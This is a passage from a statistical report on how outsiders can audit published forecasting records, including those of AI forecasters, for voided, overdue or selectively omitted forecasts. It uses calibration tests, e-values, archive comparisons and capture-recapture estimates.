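This kind of neglect can still bias a record. If an event happens, a newspaper may report it and the developer or a user notices, but somebody has to check to establish that an event didn't happen. Bosse and colleagues found this hardest with obscure administrative questions, such as whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. A web search that finds nothing proves little about such a question, whereas finding no reports of an American attack on Greenland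 would be strong evidence that there hadn't been one. They also found that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve to no. An overconfident forecaster would have given many of those plans a high probability, so its overdue forecasts about them would be mostly misses.

An expert hired by the team needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, 5,000 forecasts would take one person more than 1,000 hours. The team therefore built an automated resolver from several AI agents, and it made four errors on a random sample of 100 questions. A developer with thousands of overdue forecasts can no longer claim that resolving them is impractical, though it should publish the error rate of the resolver it uses.

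### Good reasons to void a question

Metaculus does not score questions that have no usable answer, which it divides into two kinds. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict or the expected data source has disappeared. It annuls a question if the facts are known but the question is unclear, perhaps because its author failed to foresee what happened or relied on an assumption that turned out false.

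Conditional questions are designed to become void when their condition isn't met. For example, a forecaster might give a party a 60% chance of winning an election if its leader resigns. If the leader stays, the forecast can't be scored. Metaculus and GJ Open void such questions automatically. This doesn't bias a record, because the forecasts never applied to what happened.

Metaculus also warns about badly designed questions that can only resolve as yes or be annulled, such as whether a government secretly bought a certain spyware program this year. A leak could establish a yes, but nothing could establish a no, so the question is annulled unless there is a leak. Forecasts are therefore scored only when the answer is yes, which hurts the record of a forecaster who said 10% and helps that of one who said 90%. Early resolution creates the same bias, but here waiting for the deadline doesn't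 remove it.

### Who decides, and how often?

Forecasting platforms keep wide discretion over how questions resolve. Metaculus' competition rules, last modified in June 2025, leave the final resolution of every question to its "sole discretion", and GJ Open's rules use the same phrase. If an outcome is disputed, GJ Open may consult outside experts or void the question. Manifold, a site where users bet play money on questions they write themselves, tells its moderators to ask the question's author first. If the author has disappeared, three moderators can settle an unclear case if they all agree. Otherwise the question becomes "N/A", Manifold's term for void.

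Void rates vary a good deal.

| Questions | Share void |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, historical rate as reported by Bosse and colleagues | about 8% |
| FutureSearch's 1,499 generated questions, estimated from a human check of 100 | 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) |
| The same 1,499 questions, according to the automated resolver | 0.3% |
| Good Judgment, 2025, by its own claim | 0 of 1,140 |

Bosse and colleagues take the first two rows as a sign that their system writes clearer questions than people do. The evidence for this is weak because their interval includes 8% and their questions all resolved within about three months. Metaculus asks about events years away, and it says in its guidance that good questions are harder to write the further away the event is.

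A low void rate can also mean that the resolver answered questions it should have voided. The human checker concluded that three of the 100 sampled questions should be void, but the automated resolver had voided only one of them. It voided five of the full 1,499 questions, while the human estimate implies that almost 60 should be void. The three agents that voted first, all running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, would have voided none. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

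Good Judgment's count of zero voids is therefore hard to interpret alone. At Metaculus' historical rate, about 90 of the 1,140 questions would have been voided. Careful question writing could explain some of the difference, and so could a preference for deciding unclear cases one way or the other instead of voiding them. A reader would also want to know whether the 1,140 included any conditional questions, since GJ Open's rules require it to void those whenever the condition fails.

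### How voiding can erase misses

A company that publishes its own record decides which of its own failures were unfair questions.

Suppose a company makes 100 forecasts at 80% and is calibrated, with 80 hits and 20 misses. It then voids eight questions, all of them misses. The record now shows 80 hits out of 92, or 87%, and the Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.118. If the company had voided eight questions at random, the hit rate would have stayed at about 80%. The void rate is 8% in both cases, which is normal for Metaculus, so the rate alone would not reveal the selective voiding.

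Selective voiding can happen without anyone lying, because most questions contain some loose wording and a developer is more likely to look for it after a miss. For example, a question might ask whether a minister will resign by 31 May, and on 30 May he announces his resignation, effective 6 June. If the forecast was 80%, the developer may see an obvious yes, but if it was 20%, the developer may notice that "resign" was never defined and void the question. Either decision would be defensible if the developer made it without knowing the forecast.

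Metaculus guards against this by requiring stronger evidence from anyone who first complains about a question's wording after the question has closed. GJ Open doesn't let forecasters delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, because some would do so when they expected a bad score. A company could adopt similar rules, such as fixing the grounds for voiding in advance and recording a reason and date for each void.

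### Testing the voids

An outsider can check whether voids favoured the forecaster if the void questions and their original probabilities are still on record. The outsider draws a random sample of the voids and gives several reviewers the questions and criteria, but not the probabilities. The reviewers answer yes, no or "can't be resolved". The outsider then reveals the forecasts and counts the hits among the answerable questions. If voiding didn't favour the forecaster, the hit rate should be close to that of scored forecasts with the same stated probabilities.

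Suppose the reviewers find the outcomes of 20 voided forecasts, each of which gave its favoured side an 80% chance, and the scored 80% forecasts came true 80% of the time. About 16 of the 20 should then be hits. If only nine are, chance is a poor explanation, because nine or fewer would occur about once in 1,800 tries. Thirteen hits would be weak evidence, because 13 or fewer would occur about 9% of the time. If a company has only a handful of voids, this test can't show whether it selectively voided forecasts that missed.

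Mixing in some scored questions helps keep the reviewers from knowing which ones the company voided. It can also expose unclear questions that the company kept because they came out as hits. The human check by Bosse and colleagues was somewhat similar, since it drew its 100 questions from the whole set.

A low hit rate among voided forecasts shows that voiding improved the score, but not that anyone intended this. Confusing questions may be harder to forecast, in which case even a voiding policy applied honestly would remove a disproportionate number of misses.

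### Putting limits on the missing scores

If nobody can find out the missing outcomes, a reader can still calculate how much they could matter. Take a record of 100 forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Eighty have outcomes and a mean Brier score of 0.15. The other 20, overdue or void, each gave the favoured side 80%. If all 20 were hits, each would score 0.04, and the overall score would be

(80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.04)/100 = 0.128.

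If all 20 were misses, each would score 0.64, and the overall score would be

(80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.64)/100 = 0.248.

The true score lies between these worst-case bounds, whatever the reason for the gaps. Here even the upper bound is just below 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so this forecaster did at least slightly better than that.

The distance between the bounds depends on how many forecasts are missing and how far their probabilities are from 50%. A missing forecast with probability p scores either p² or (1 − p)², which differ by |2p − 1|. The distance between the bounds is the sum of these differences divided by the total number of forecasts. Here is the same record with different probabilities on the 20 missing forecasts.

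| Probability of the favoured side | Best overall score | Worst overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 60% | 0.152 | 0.192 |
| 80% | 0.128 | 0.248 |
| 95% | 0.121 | 0.301 |

Missing forecasts of 50% add no uncertainty to the average score, because each scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Missing forecasts of 95% could make a good record worse than always forecasting 50%. The bounds don't narrow as a record grows if the same share of forecasts is missing. With 10,000 forecasts and a fifth of them missing, the range in the third row would still be 0.128 to 0.248.

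The same method works for calibration. If 32 of 40 scored forecasts at 80% came true, the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. If ten more 80% forecasts are missing, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 64% to 84%.

Most published scores rest on a much stronger assumption, which is usually unstated. Reporting 0.15 for the record above assumes that the 20 missing forecasts would also have averaged 0.15. A more careful method estimates the missing results from scored forecasts made at the same probability. If the scored 80% forecasts came true 75% of the time, a reader can assume that 15 of the 20 missing ones did too, which gives an overall score of 0.158.

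This assumption is reasonable when the cause of the gap had nothing to do with the outcome. One of the three void questions in the FutureSearch sample depended on data that the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown, which was unrelated to whether the forecast was about to fail. A developer who can resolve only some forecasts could also meet this condition by choosing them at random. The assumption fails for questions that resolved early, for overdue forecasts where a yes would have made the news, and for voids that the developer declared after seeing what happened.

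A reader can also calculate how many misses would change the verdict. In the 100-forecast record, each miss among the missing 20 adds 0.006 to the best possible score of 0.128. If a rival scored 0.18 on the same questions, nine misses would put the rival ahead. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time would have nine or more misses in 20 only about 1% of the time, but nine is quite believable if the developer picked which questions to void.

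The developer can usually resolve overdue forecasts by looking up the answers. At 13 minutes each, 20 forecasts would take about four hours and 20 minutes.

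## Can the published forecasts alone reveal selective reporting?

Published forecasts can sometimes reveal selective reporting. If a calibrated forecaster hides some of its misses, its published record will have more hits than its probabilities implied, and an outsider can measure that surplus from the record alone. But a forecaster that hides nothing will also produce a surplus if its probabilities are too cautious, and a record with no surplus can still be missing many forecasts.

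### Counting the surplus

Let p be the probability that a forecast gave to its favoured side, so a 20% chance of "yes" counts as an 80% chance of "no". If the forecaster is calibrated and the record is complete, the expected number of hits is the sum of these probabilities. The actual number varies around that by chance. If the outcomes are independent, each forecast adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and the square root of the variance is the typical size of the chance error. The excess-success test divides the surplus by that error:

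z = (hits − Σp) / √Σp(1 − p)

The calibrated forecaster who dropped half of its misses published 85 forecasts at 70%, of which 70 were hits. The expected number of hits is 85 × 0.7 = 59.5, so the surplus is 10.5. The standard deviation is √(85 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 4.22, which makes z about 2.5. A calibrated forecaster with a complete record would get 70 or more hits out of 85 about 0.7% of the time.

An observer who accepts a false alarm one time in twenty would set the threshold at z = 1.645. Only a surplus of hits counts as evidence of missing failures, since a shortfall suggests overconfidence.

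The calculation must use each forecast's first probability, because later edits can hide deletions. If the developer also edits 30 of the 70 hits from 70% to 95% after the outcomes are known, the expected number of hits rises to 67 and z falls to 0.8. The observer should also leave out questions whose deadlines haven't passed, since early resolutions can also create a surplus.

### How much omission can the test find?

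The power of a test is its chance of detecting a problem that exists. In the table below, a calibrated forecaster makes all its forecasts at 70%, publishes every hit and drops some of its misses. Each entry is the test's power, the chance that z exceeds 1.645.

| Published forecasts | 10% of misses dropped | 25% dropped | 50% dropped | 75% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 19% | 61% | 98% |
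| 100 | 12% | 34% | 90% | over 99% |
| 200 | 17% | 56% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A company that publishes 50 forecasts and drops a quarter of its misses will pass the test four times out of five. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a record is complete, unless the record is long.

Power also depends on how confident the forecasts are. With 100 published forecasts and half the misses dropped, the test detects the omissions 93% of the time if every forecast was at 60%, but only 57% of the time if every forecast was at 90%. A calibrated forecaster has few misses at 90%, so dropping half of them creates only a small surplus of hits.

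Very long records have the opposite problem, because the test becomes too sensitive. With 10,000 forecasts at 70%, dropping 3.6% of the misses gives the test an even chance of flagging the record. But it would be equally likely to flag an honest forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70.8% of the time, and nobody would call that forecaster badly calibrated. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) makes this objection to a related test. That test uses perfect prediction as its benchmark, which is unrealistic, so a large enough sample will nearly always show a significant departure from it. In a long record, the size of the surplus is more informative than z.

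### Why a surplus points to the outcomes

Leaving forecasts out does not always create a surplus. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be calibrated, in the long run, on any subset of its forecasts, however arbitrary, as long as whoever picks the subset decides on each forecast before its outcome is known. The result fails if the selection can depend on the outcome. Dawid notes that someone could then reduce the observed frequency to zero by including only the events that didn't happen.

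If a company is calibrated on its election forecasts, or on its forecasts above 80%, it can therefore publish only those without producing a surplus. But a forecaster can be calibrated on average while being too cautious about elections and too confident about sport. Publishing only the election forecasts would then produce a surplus, even if the company had decided to do so in advance.

The excess-success test belongs to a family of calibration tests with the same structure. Lai and colleagues give the general form, which comes from Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid (1993). Write Y for the result, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and give each forecast a weight w that depends only on information available before the outcome. Then

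z = Σw(Y − p) / √Σw²p(1 − p)

approximately follows the standard bell curve in a long record, if the probabilities are right. Setting every weight to 1 gives the excess-success test.

Spiegelhalter's 1986 test compares the Brier score with the score expected if the forecaster's probabilities are correct. For a single forecast, the squared error minus its expected value is (Y − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to (1 − 2p)(Y − p). His test therefore weights each forecast in proportion to its distance from 50%. If all the forecasts have the same probability, as in the record of 85, the two tests give the same z apart from its sign.

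The excess-success test and Spiegelhalter's test can give different results when a developer hides only misses on high-confidence forecasts. Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 60% and 100 at 90%, and drops eight of the ten misses at 90%. The published record has 150 hits against an expected 142.8, so the excess-success z is only 1.3. The 60% forecasts contribute most of the chance variation and none of the surplus. Spiegelhalter's test gives them less weight, which raises z to 2.3. An observer can run both tests but should choose beforehand which one to rely on, because picking the larger z afterwards raises the false-alarm rate.

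### Correlated outcomes

The denominator of the excess-success test is calculated on the assumption that one forecast's success doesn't make another's more likely. Forecasts about the same election, oil price or war violate that assumption because they tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose the 85 forecasts include five on each of 17 elections. If any two results from the same election have correlation ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + 4ρ. With ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the 85 forecasts provide about as much information as 28 independent ones, and z falls from 2.5 to 1.4, which is below the threshold. If all five forecasts on an election always succeeded or failed together, the record would be equivalent to 17 independent forecasts and z would be 1.1.

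Dependence between outcomes does less harm when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, as Dawid's weather forecaster does by predicting one day ahead. Wet days may cluster, but a good forecaster has already allowed for this in the next day's probability, so the remaining errors don't build up. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid's version of the test relies on this, and Lai and colleagues list it as an advantage over Spiegelhalter's, which assumes independence.

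An AI company that generates a thousand forecasts in an afternoon is in a different position, because it makes all of them before any outcome is known. Dawid discusses earlier studies of this situation, in which people estimated unrelated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. If 80% of the true values turned out to be above a person's middle estimates, that result would be almost impossible if the errors were independent. One author concluded that such estimates are related simply because the same person made them. The same applies to a thousand answers from one language model, which may share a blind spot even across unrelated subjects.

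An outsider rarely knows ρ. The simplest precaution is to group the forecasts by underlying event, draw one at random from each group and run the test on those. This discards data, but it removes the most obvious source of false alarms.

### Checking a record as it grows

The 5% false-alarm rate applies when a customer fixes the number of forecasts in advance and runs the test once. A customer who recalculates z every week and complains the first time it passes 1.645 has many chances to be misled by luck. If the record kept growing and the customer never stopped checking, a false alarm would be certain eventually.

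Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, measured the effect in a simulation. They compared the Brier scores of two equally good forecasters using standard tests at the 5% level, so any significant difference was a false alarm. When the observer could stop early after seeing a significant difference, the false alarm rate was as high as 15%. With 600 forecasts and interim checks after 150, 300 and 450, it was 12%. Repeatedly checking a single record for missing failures inflates false alarms in the same way.

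Waiting until a fixed date to run a test can hide a bias. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year and notices a strong bias after six months. She can't validly run the planned test early, because the data prompted her to run it. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out. Similarly, if a developer dropped misses from one version of its AI system and then released an overconfident version, the two biases could cancel out in the published record.

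Both papers use e-values, which let an observer check as often as they like. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of imaginary bets against the claim being tested. Here, the claim is that the record is complete and the forecaster is calibrated.

1. Start with £1 of imaginary money.
2. Before looking at the result of the next forecast, choose a rival probability q. If the forecast gave its favoured side 70%, an observer who suspects that half the misses are missing would choose 82%.
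3. If the forecast was a hit, multiply the money by q/p. If it was a miss, multiply it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Here the multipliers are about 1.18 and 0.59.
4. Carry the money forward to the next forecast, and reject the claim if the total ever reaches £20.

If the claim is true, the bets are fair. A hit has probability p, so the average multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1. Someone who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning £1 into £20. This limit covers the whole series of bets, so the observer can check after every forecast and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

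For the record with 70 hits and 15 misses, the final total is about £30, enough to reject the claim. If half the misses are unpublished, the total grows by about 4% per published forecast, so it takes about 75 forecasts to reach £20. If only a tenth are unpublished, it takes about 2,600, even with the best possible q.

A poor choice of q produces weaker evidence. An observer who expected three quarters of the misses to have been left out would choose 90% and finish the same record with only £3. The observer can change q for later forecasts, but not for forecasts whose results they have already seen.

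This flexibility reduces the test's statistical power. The £30 corresponds to a p-value of at most about 0.03, whereas the ordinary test gave 0.007 for the same record. Henzi and Ziegel also found lower power in their simulations, but when they compared ten years of rain forecasts for four airports, e-values and ordinary tests mostly led to the same conclusions.

Multiplying e-values is valid when the outcomes are independent or when each forecast already takes account of the earlier outcomes. Five simultaneous forecasts about one election are likely to have correlated outcomes, so the observer can instead split the money equally among five separate bets, which means averaging the five multipliers. The average is still an e-value, whatever the correlation.

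### A similar test in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because journals may publish successful trials but not failed ones. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, proposed estimating how many studies should have reached statistical significance and comparing this with the number that did. A significant result corresponds to a hit, and a study's power corresponds to the stated probability. They presented the test as a check for an excess from any cause, including selective publication and fabricated data.

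Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess of statistically significant results in six of eight large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. They also warned that their test was exploratory, could depend on prior assumptions and typically had low power because few studies address any one question.

Later criticism has focused on how the test estimates the expected number of successes. According to *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026), it uses the average effect in the published studies. Selective publication inflates that average, which raises the expected number of successes and hides part of the excess. The test also treats every study as if it measured the same true effect. It can wrongly suggest bias if it underestimates average power, according to the blog Replication Index.

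A forecasting record avoids the first difficulty because the forecaster stated the probabilities before the outcomes were known, so nobody has to estimate them from results that selection may already have distorted. False alarms are still possible. If a forecaster says 70% when the true chance is 82%, even its complete record will show more successes than it forecast.

Schimmack used simulations to test six methods of detecting publication bias. One of them, a 2021 successor to the original test, allows true effects to differ between studies. He varied the number of studies, the spread of effects and the type of selection across 5,184 conditions, with about 70% of the non-significant results missing in the biased cases. No method's average power came near the conventional target of 80%. In one set of conditions, where selection became gradually stricter instead of changing abruptly at the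 significance threshold, the better of the two leading methods detected bias 74% of the time with 1,000 studies. Its power fell to 33% when a fifth of the significant results were false positives.

These figures are much worse than those in the power table above, which assumes that the true chance of success equals the stated one. If that assumption is doubtful, the excess-success test is probably less informative too.

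Schimmack recommends estimating how much bias the data allow instead of asking only whether a test is significant. For forecasts, this is easy to do by dividing the published odds of a hit by the stated odds, which shows how far the published ratio of hits to misses is from what it should be. Schimmack uses an equivalent formula to estimate the share of non-significant studies that were published. If 70 of 85 published forecasts made at 70% were hits, the ratio is twice as high as it should be. Assuming the forecaster is calibrated and published every hit, the estimate is that half the misses are missing, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 13% to 71%.

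A confidence interval for the share of misses omitted is useful when a shorter record gives a small z. With 15 hits out of 20 forecasts at 70%, z is only 0.5, which a reader might mistake for evidence that the record is complete. The interval includes zero but extends to 72%.

### Is the forecaster hiding misses or just too cautious?

A surplus of hits can come from honest underconfidence, which an AI forecaster could easily have. Its developer might train it to hedge, or might average the forecasts from several runs that each found different evidence. Such averaging tends to leave the final probability too close to 50%.

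Either explanation would produce the 82% hit rate on the 85 forecasts at 70%, so those forecasts can't distinguish between them. Forecasts at other probabilities, especially those near 50%, can help.

Omission adds a constant to the log-odds of a hit, so on that scale it affects a 55% forecast as much as a 90% one. Ordinary underconfidence, where the forecaster's probabilities are too close to 50%, instead multiplies the log-odds by some factor, which has little effect on forecasts near 50%. Here are two forecasters whose records look identical at 70%.

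| Stated probability of the favoured side | Calibrated, half of misses missing | Complete record, underconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 68% | 52% |
| 55% | 71% | 59% |
| 60% | 75% | 68% |
| 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |

A forecaster that gives an event a 51% chance is saying it has almost no idea whether the event will happen. If its 51% favourites then win two times out of three, it is natural to suspect selective reporting.

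An observer can use the whole record by fitting a line, a method that Lai and colleagues credit to Cox (1958):

log-odds of a hit = β₁ + β₂ × stated log-odds

For a complete and calibrated record, β₁ is 0 and β₂ is 1. Dropping half the misses at every probability raises β₁ to 0.69 and leaves β₂ at 1. The underconfident forecaster in the table has a β₁ of 0 and a β₂ of 1.82. The intercept β₁ is the log-odds of a hit at a stated probability of 50%, so a record of only confident forecasts will give a poor estimate of it.

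It also helps to look separately at forecasts above and below 50%. Dropping half the misses from a calibrated record pushes the published frequencies away from 50%, to 71% for events given a 55% chance and 29% for events given 45%. A forecaster who underestimates how often events happen would instead have frequencies that are too high on both sides of 50%.

The near-50% check is deduced from the omission formula and is not an established test with a known error rate. It can miss selective reporting if a developer hides only its most embarrassing failures, because the misses at 55% stay in the record and the frequencies there look normal. It can also miss it if the record contains too few cautious forecasts. An observer needs about 100 independent forecasts at 55% to have an 80% chance of telling 71% from 59%.

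The check can also wrongly flag an honest forecaster for selective reporting. Suppose a language model hedges by forecasting 55% for events it has assessed as likely. Its complete record could show those events happening 71% of the time. The check assumes that underconfidence disappears near 50%, but a forecaster's underconfidence doesn't have to follow that pattern.

### Selection that leaves no trace

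Published probabilities and outcomes can never prove selective reporting by themselves. For any published calibration table, an honest forecaster whose events happen at the frequencies in that table would have a complete record that looks the same. A test also needs an assumption about how an honest forecaster would behave, such as good calibration or, for the near-50% check, ordinary underconfidence.

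Researchers have studied the same question for p-hacking, which means trying several analyses or measurements and reporting the one with the most impressive result. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, studies the t-statistics that a field publishes. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Without selective reporting, each t-statistic is a true effect plus random noise that follows a bell curve, which smooths the distribution of published results. Selective reporting is detectable only if it produces a distribution that no set of true effects plus this noise could produce.

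Some kinds of selection always fail this standard. Suppose researchers run a second test only when their first result isn't significant, and then report the larger of the two results. The distribution of reported results then jumps at the significance threshold. A literature without selective reporting can't have such a jump, because noise would smooth it out.

If researchers always run two tests and report only the larger result, there is no threshold to produce a jump in the published results. Faridani proves that whether this selection is detectable depends on the true effects. If those effects vary enough, following a bell curve about as wide as the noise, the published results have the same distribution as results reported without selection from a literature with larger effects.

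Other practices can't be detected whatever the true effects are. An editor might publish each result with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that the true effect is positive. If the true effects follow a standard bell curve centred on zero, the published results look exactly like those of an honest literature in which every effect is positive, although a third of them come from negative effects. Researchers can also report standard errors that are too small. In Faridani's example, none of the treatments works and every standard error is half its proper size. About 33% of the studies, instead of 5%, then find a significant effect, yet the distribution of results looks like that of an honest literature with many real effects.

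Small amounts of selective reporting are hard to detect, even when they leave a trace in principle. If the true effects are spread over a range of values and about 1/√n of researchers select their results, where n is the number of published results, no valid test detects the selection more often than it raises false alarms. For 10,000 results, that share is about 1%.

Every forecast comes with a stated chance of success, which t-statistics lack, and the excess-success test depends on it. If a forecaster drops half its misses, the frequency of "yes" jumps from about 33% just below a stated 50% to about 67% just above it. Honest reporting could not produce a jump like that in t-statistics, because their known amount of noise rules it out. Forecasts have no such known noise, so a forecaster with an odd habit of hedging could produce the same jump without dropping any misses.

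The jump at 50% can still expose a developer who omits misses to hide overconfidence, as long as the developer drops the same share of misses at every probability. The forecaster whose omissions made its 80% forecasts look perfectly calibrated has a z of zero on those forecasts, but its 60% forecasts have a published hit rate of 77%, which would still reveal the omissions.

A developer who chooses the share separately for each probability avoids this. In the earlier example with 300 forecasts, the developer dropped 20 misses, all from the overconfident 90% group. The probabilities of the remaining 280 forecasts add up to 202 expected hits, which matches the actual number. The excess-success test and Spiegelhalter's test both give a z of zero, Cox's line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and the frequencies near 50% are normal. No statistical test on those 280 probabilities and outcomes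 can detect the 20 missing forecasts, because a calibrated forecaster with a complete record could have produced the same numbers.

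## How can an outsider find forecasts that the record leaves out?

Copies of forecasts missing from the published record may survive in places the developer doesn't control. An outsider can collect these copies into a second list and compare it with the record. This can reveal gaps that aren't always detectable from the remaining forecasts alone, and show roughly how many forecasts are missing and whether most of them were wrong.

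### Where copies survive

A tournament is the best source, because the organiser sets the questions and stores the answers. If a company entered the spring 2026 Metaculus bot tournament and also publishes a list of "all our forecasts", an outsider can check that list against the bot's answers to the 297 scored questions. This check doesn't cover forecasts that the company made elsewhere.

Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, save dated copies of public pages. If a forecast appears in the March copy of a page but not in the September copy, somebody removed, renamed or moved it. A developer who deletes only misses has to wait for each outcome, so the misses stay online until then. If an archive copies the page once a month, a forecast with a three-month deadline should appear in about three copies. A forecast that stayed online for only three days would have about a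 one in ten chance of appearing in a copy.

Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2011) audited databases to which hedge funds voluntarily report their returns by comparing successive copies. Nearly 40% of the 18,382 funds had changed at least one past return, and over 20% had changed a monthly return by at least 0.5%. Downward revisions were more common than upward ones. Even so, the published version of the study, *Change You Can Believe In?*, found that funds that substantially revised their histories later performed worse than funds that never did.

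*Analysts' annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* compared 2009 and 2015 copies of the database and found that forecasts for the same historical period were more accurate and less biased in the newer copy. A difference between copies doesn't prove misconduct. Ljungqvist and colleagues had to withdraw the first draft of their study of the same company's data after the company gave them new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. An outsider who finds a missing forecast should ask the developer about it before alleging that anyone hid it.

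Some developers also offer a feed, which sends each new entry to subscribers' software, or a programming interface, which lets a program request the website's data. Feed software often keeps its copy of an entry after the developer deletes the original, and a programming interface may return entries that the website no longer displays. But the developer can remove a forecast from either one at any time, so an outsider has to start saving the data before that happens.

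Social media platforms date each post, and replies or quotations often remain after a post is deleted. Screenshots are weaker evidence because they are easy to fake. Companies have good reason to post their boldest or most successful forecasts, so their posts are a poor guide to how many forecasts they made.

Customers who receive forecasts by email have copies that the developer can't take back. An outsider should ask several customers for their copies, because a dishonest forecaster can send them different predictions. For example, someone could write to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, he could write only to the people who got the correct prediction, splitting them in half again. After ten weeks, one person would have received ten correct predictions in a row, and that person's emails would match a published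 record of ten hits.

### Checking a sample

Suppose an outsider collects 60 forecasts from subscribers' emails and finds all of them in a published record of several thousand. If the developer had left out a share m of its forecasts, the chance of finding all 60 would be (1 − m)⁶⁰. At m = 5% that chance is 4.6%, so the outsider can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the forecasts are missing. The limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 forecasts.

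If six of the 60 were absent, the best estimate would be that 10% of all forecasts are missing, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%.

A record that leaves out at most 5% of forecasts can still overstate accuracy if the missing forecasts are all misses. A calibrated forecaster with 1,000 forecasts at 80% has about 200 misses. Leaving out 50 of those, or a quarter, would remove only 5% of its forecasts but raise its hit rate from 80% to 84%. An outsider can guard against this by collecting known misses instead of forecasts in general. If the outsider collects 60 misses and all of them are in the record, the record leaves out at most about 5% of the misses.

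The calculation works only if dropped forecasts were as likely to enter the sample as the ones the developer kept. Forecasts that journalists quoted are easy to collect, but they would also be the hardest for a developer to delete unnoticed, so a sample of them would make the record look more complete than it is. A random sample of all the forecasts a subscriber received is better.

### Comparing two archives

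With two independent collections of forecasts, an outsider can also estimate how many are in neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one subscriber's emails contain 120 forecasts and a web archive contains 90, with 72 in both. The emails therefore include 72 of the archive's 90 forecasts, or 80%. If they include the same share of all the forecasts, the total is 120/0.8 = 150. In general,

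estimated total = (number in A × number in B) / number in both

The two collections together contain 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different forecasts, so about 12 of the estimated 150 are in neither. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 140 to 160. If the company's website lists 118 forecasts, about 32 are missing.

This estimate assumes that a forecast's presence in one collection doesn't change how likely it is to be in the other. In practice, prominent forecasts are likely to be in both. Here is one way the same totals could arise if the company really made 210 forecasts, 80 prominent and 130 obscure.

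| Forecasts | In the emails | In the web archive | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 80 | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Obscure | 40 | 26 | 8 | 130 |
| Both kinds pooled | 120 | 90 | 72 | 150 |

Within each kind, the emails and the archive are independent, so the formula gives the right answer. Pooling the two kinds gives 150, which is 60 too few, because the prominent forecasts inflate the overlap. An outsider can reduce this bias by estimating the number of forecasts of each kind separately and adding the results, if they can tell which differences matter.

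The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one subscriber bought mainly political forecasts and another bought mainly economic ones, because their copies will have few forecasts in common. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If the developer reworded some questions and the outsider failed to recognise 12 of the 72 shared forecasts, the estimate would rise from 150 to 180.

The method estimates only how many forecasts were public or reached a customer, because neither collection can contain a forecast that the company never released.

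### Serial numbers

Many websites number their entries in order, and the number often appears in the page's address. If every published forecast has a visible number, an outsider can count the missing ones. A record with 380 entries, the last numbered 475, has 95 missing numbers.

An outsider who has only scattered copies can estimate the total from the highest number among them. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks in this way. If k numbers are a random sample from 1 to N, and the highest is m, the estimate is

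N ≈ m + m/k − 1

The unseen stretch above the highest number should be about as long as the average gap between the numbers below it, so with 20 saved forecasts and a highest number of 475, the estimate is 475 + 23.75 − 1, or about 498. The total can't be below 475, and with 95% confidence it is no more than about 552. If the website lists 380 forecasts, about 118 numbers are unaccounted for.

The formula needs a random sample. Twenty copies all from the company's first month would reveal little about how many forecasts it made later. More simply, a customer can order one forecast at the start of a month and another at the end, then subtract the first forecast's number from the second's.

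A gap in the forecasts' ID numbers doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast is missing. Some databases skip a number when an attempt to save an entry fails, and developers use up others on drafts and tests. A site may also number its forecasts, news articles and user comments in a single sequence. If the IDs are random strings of characters, an outsider can't use them to estimate the total. Gaps are most useful for deciding which pages to look for in an archive, which may still have copies.

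### Were the missing forecasts mostly misses?

An outsider who has recovered missing forecasts can check how they turned out and compare their miss rate with that of the listed forecasts. Suppose the emails and the web archive contain 138 forecasts, of which 110 are on the company's website and 28 aren't.

| | Hits | Misses | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the website | 88 | 22 | 20% |
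| Missing from the website | 14 | 14 | 50% |

If the omissions were unrelated to the outcomes, 14 or more of the 36 misses would be among the 28 omitted forecasts only about once in 500 tries. This calculation uses Fisher's exact test, which works even when the numbers are small.

The table also gives the selection rates, which a reader can't learn from the website alone. The website shows 88 of the 102 hits (86%) and 22 of the 36 misses (61%), so the ratio a/b is about 1.41. The published odds of a hit are 88 to 22, or 4. Dividing by 1.41 gives odds of 2.83, which correspond to a hit rate of 74% instead of the published 80%.

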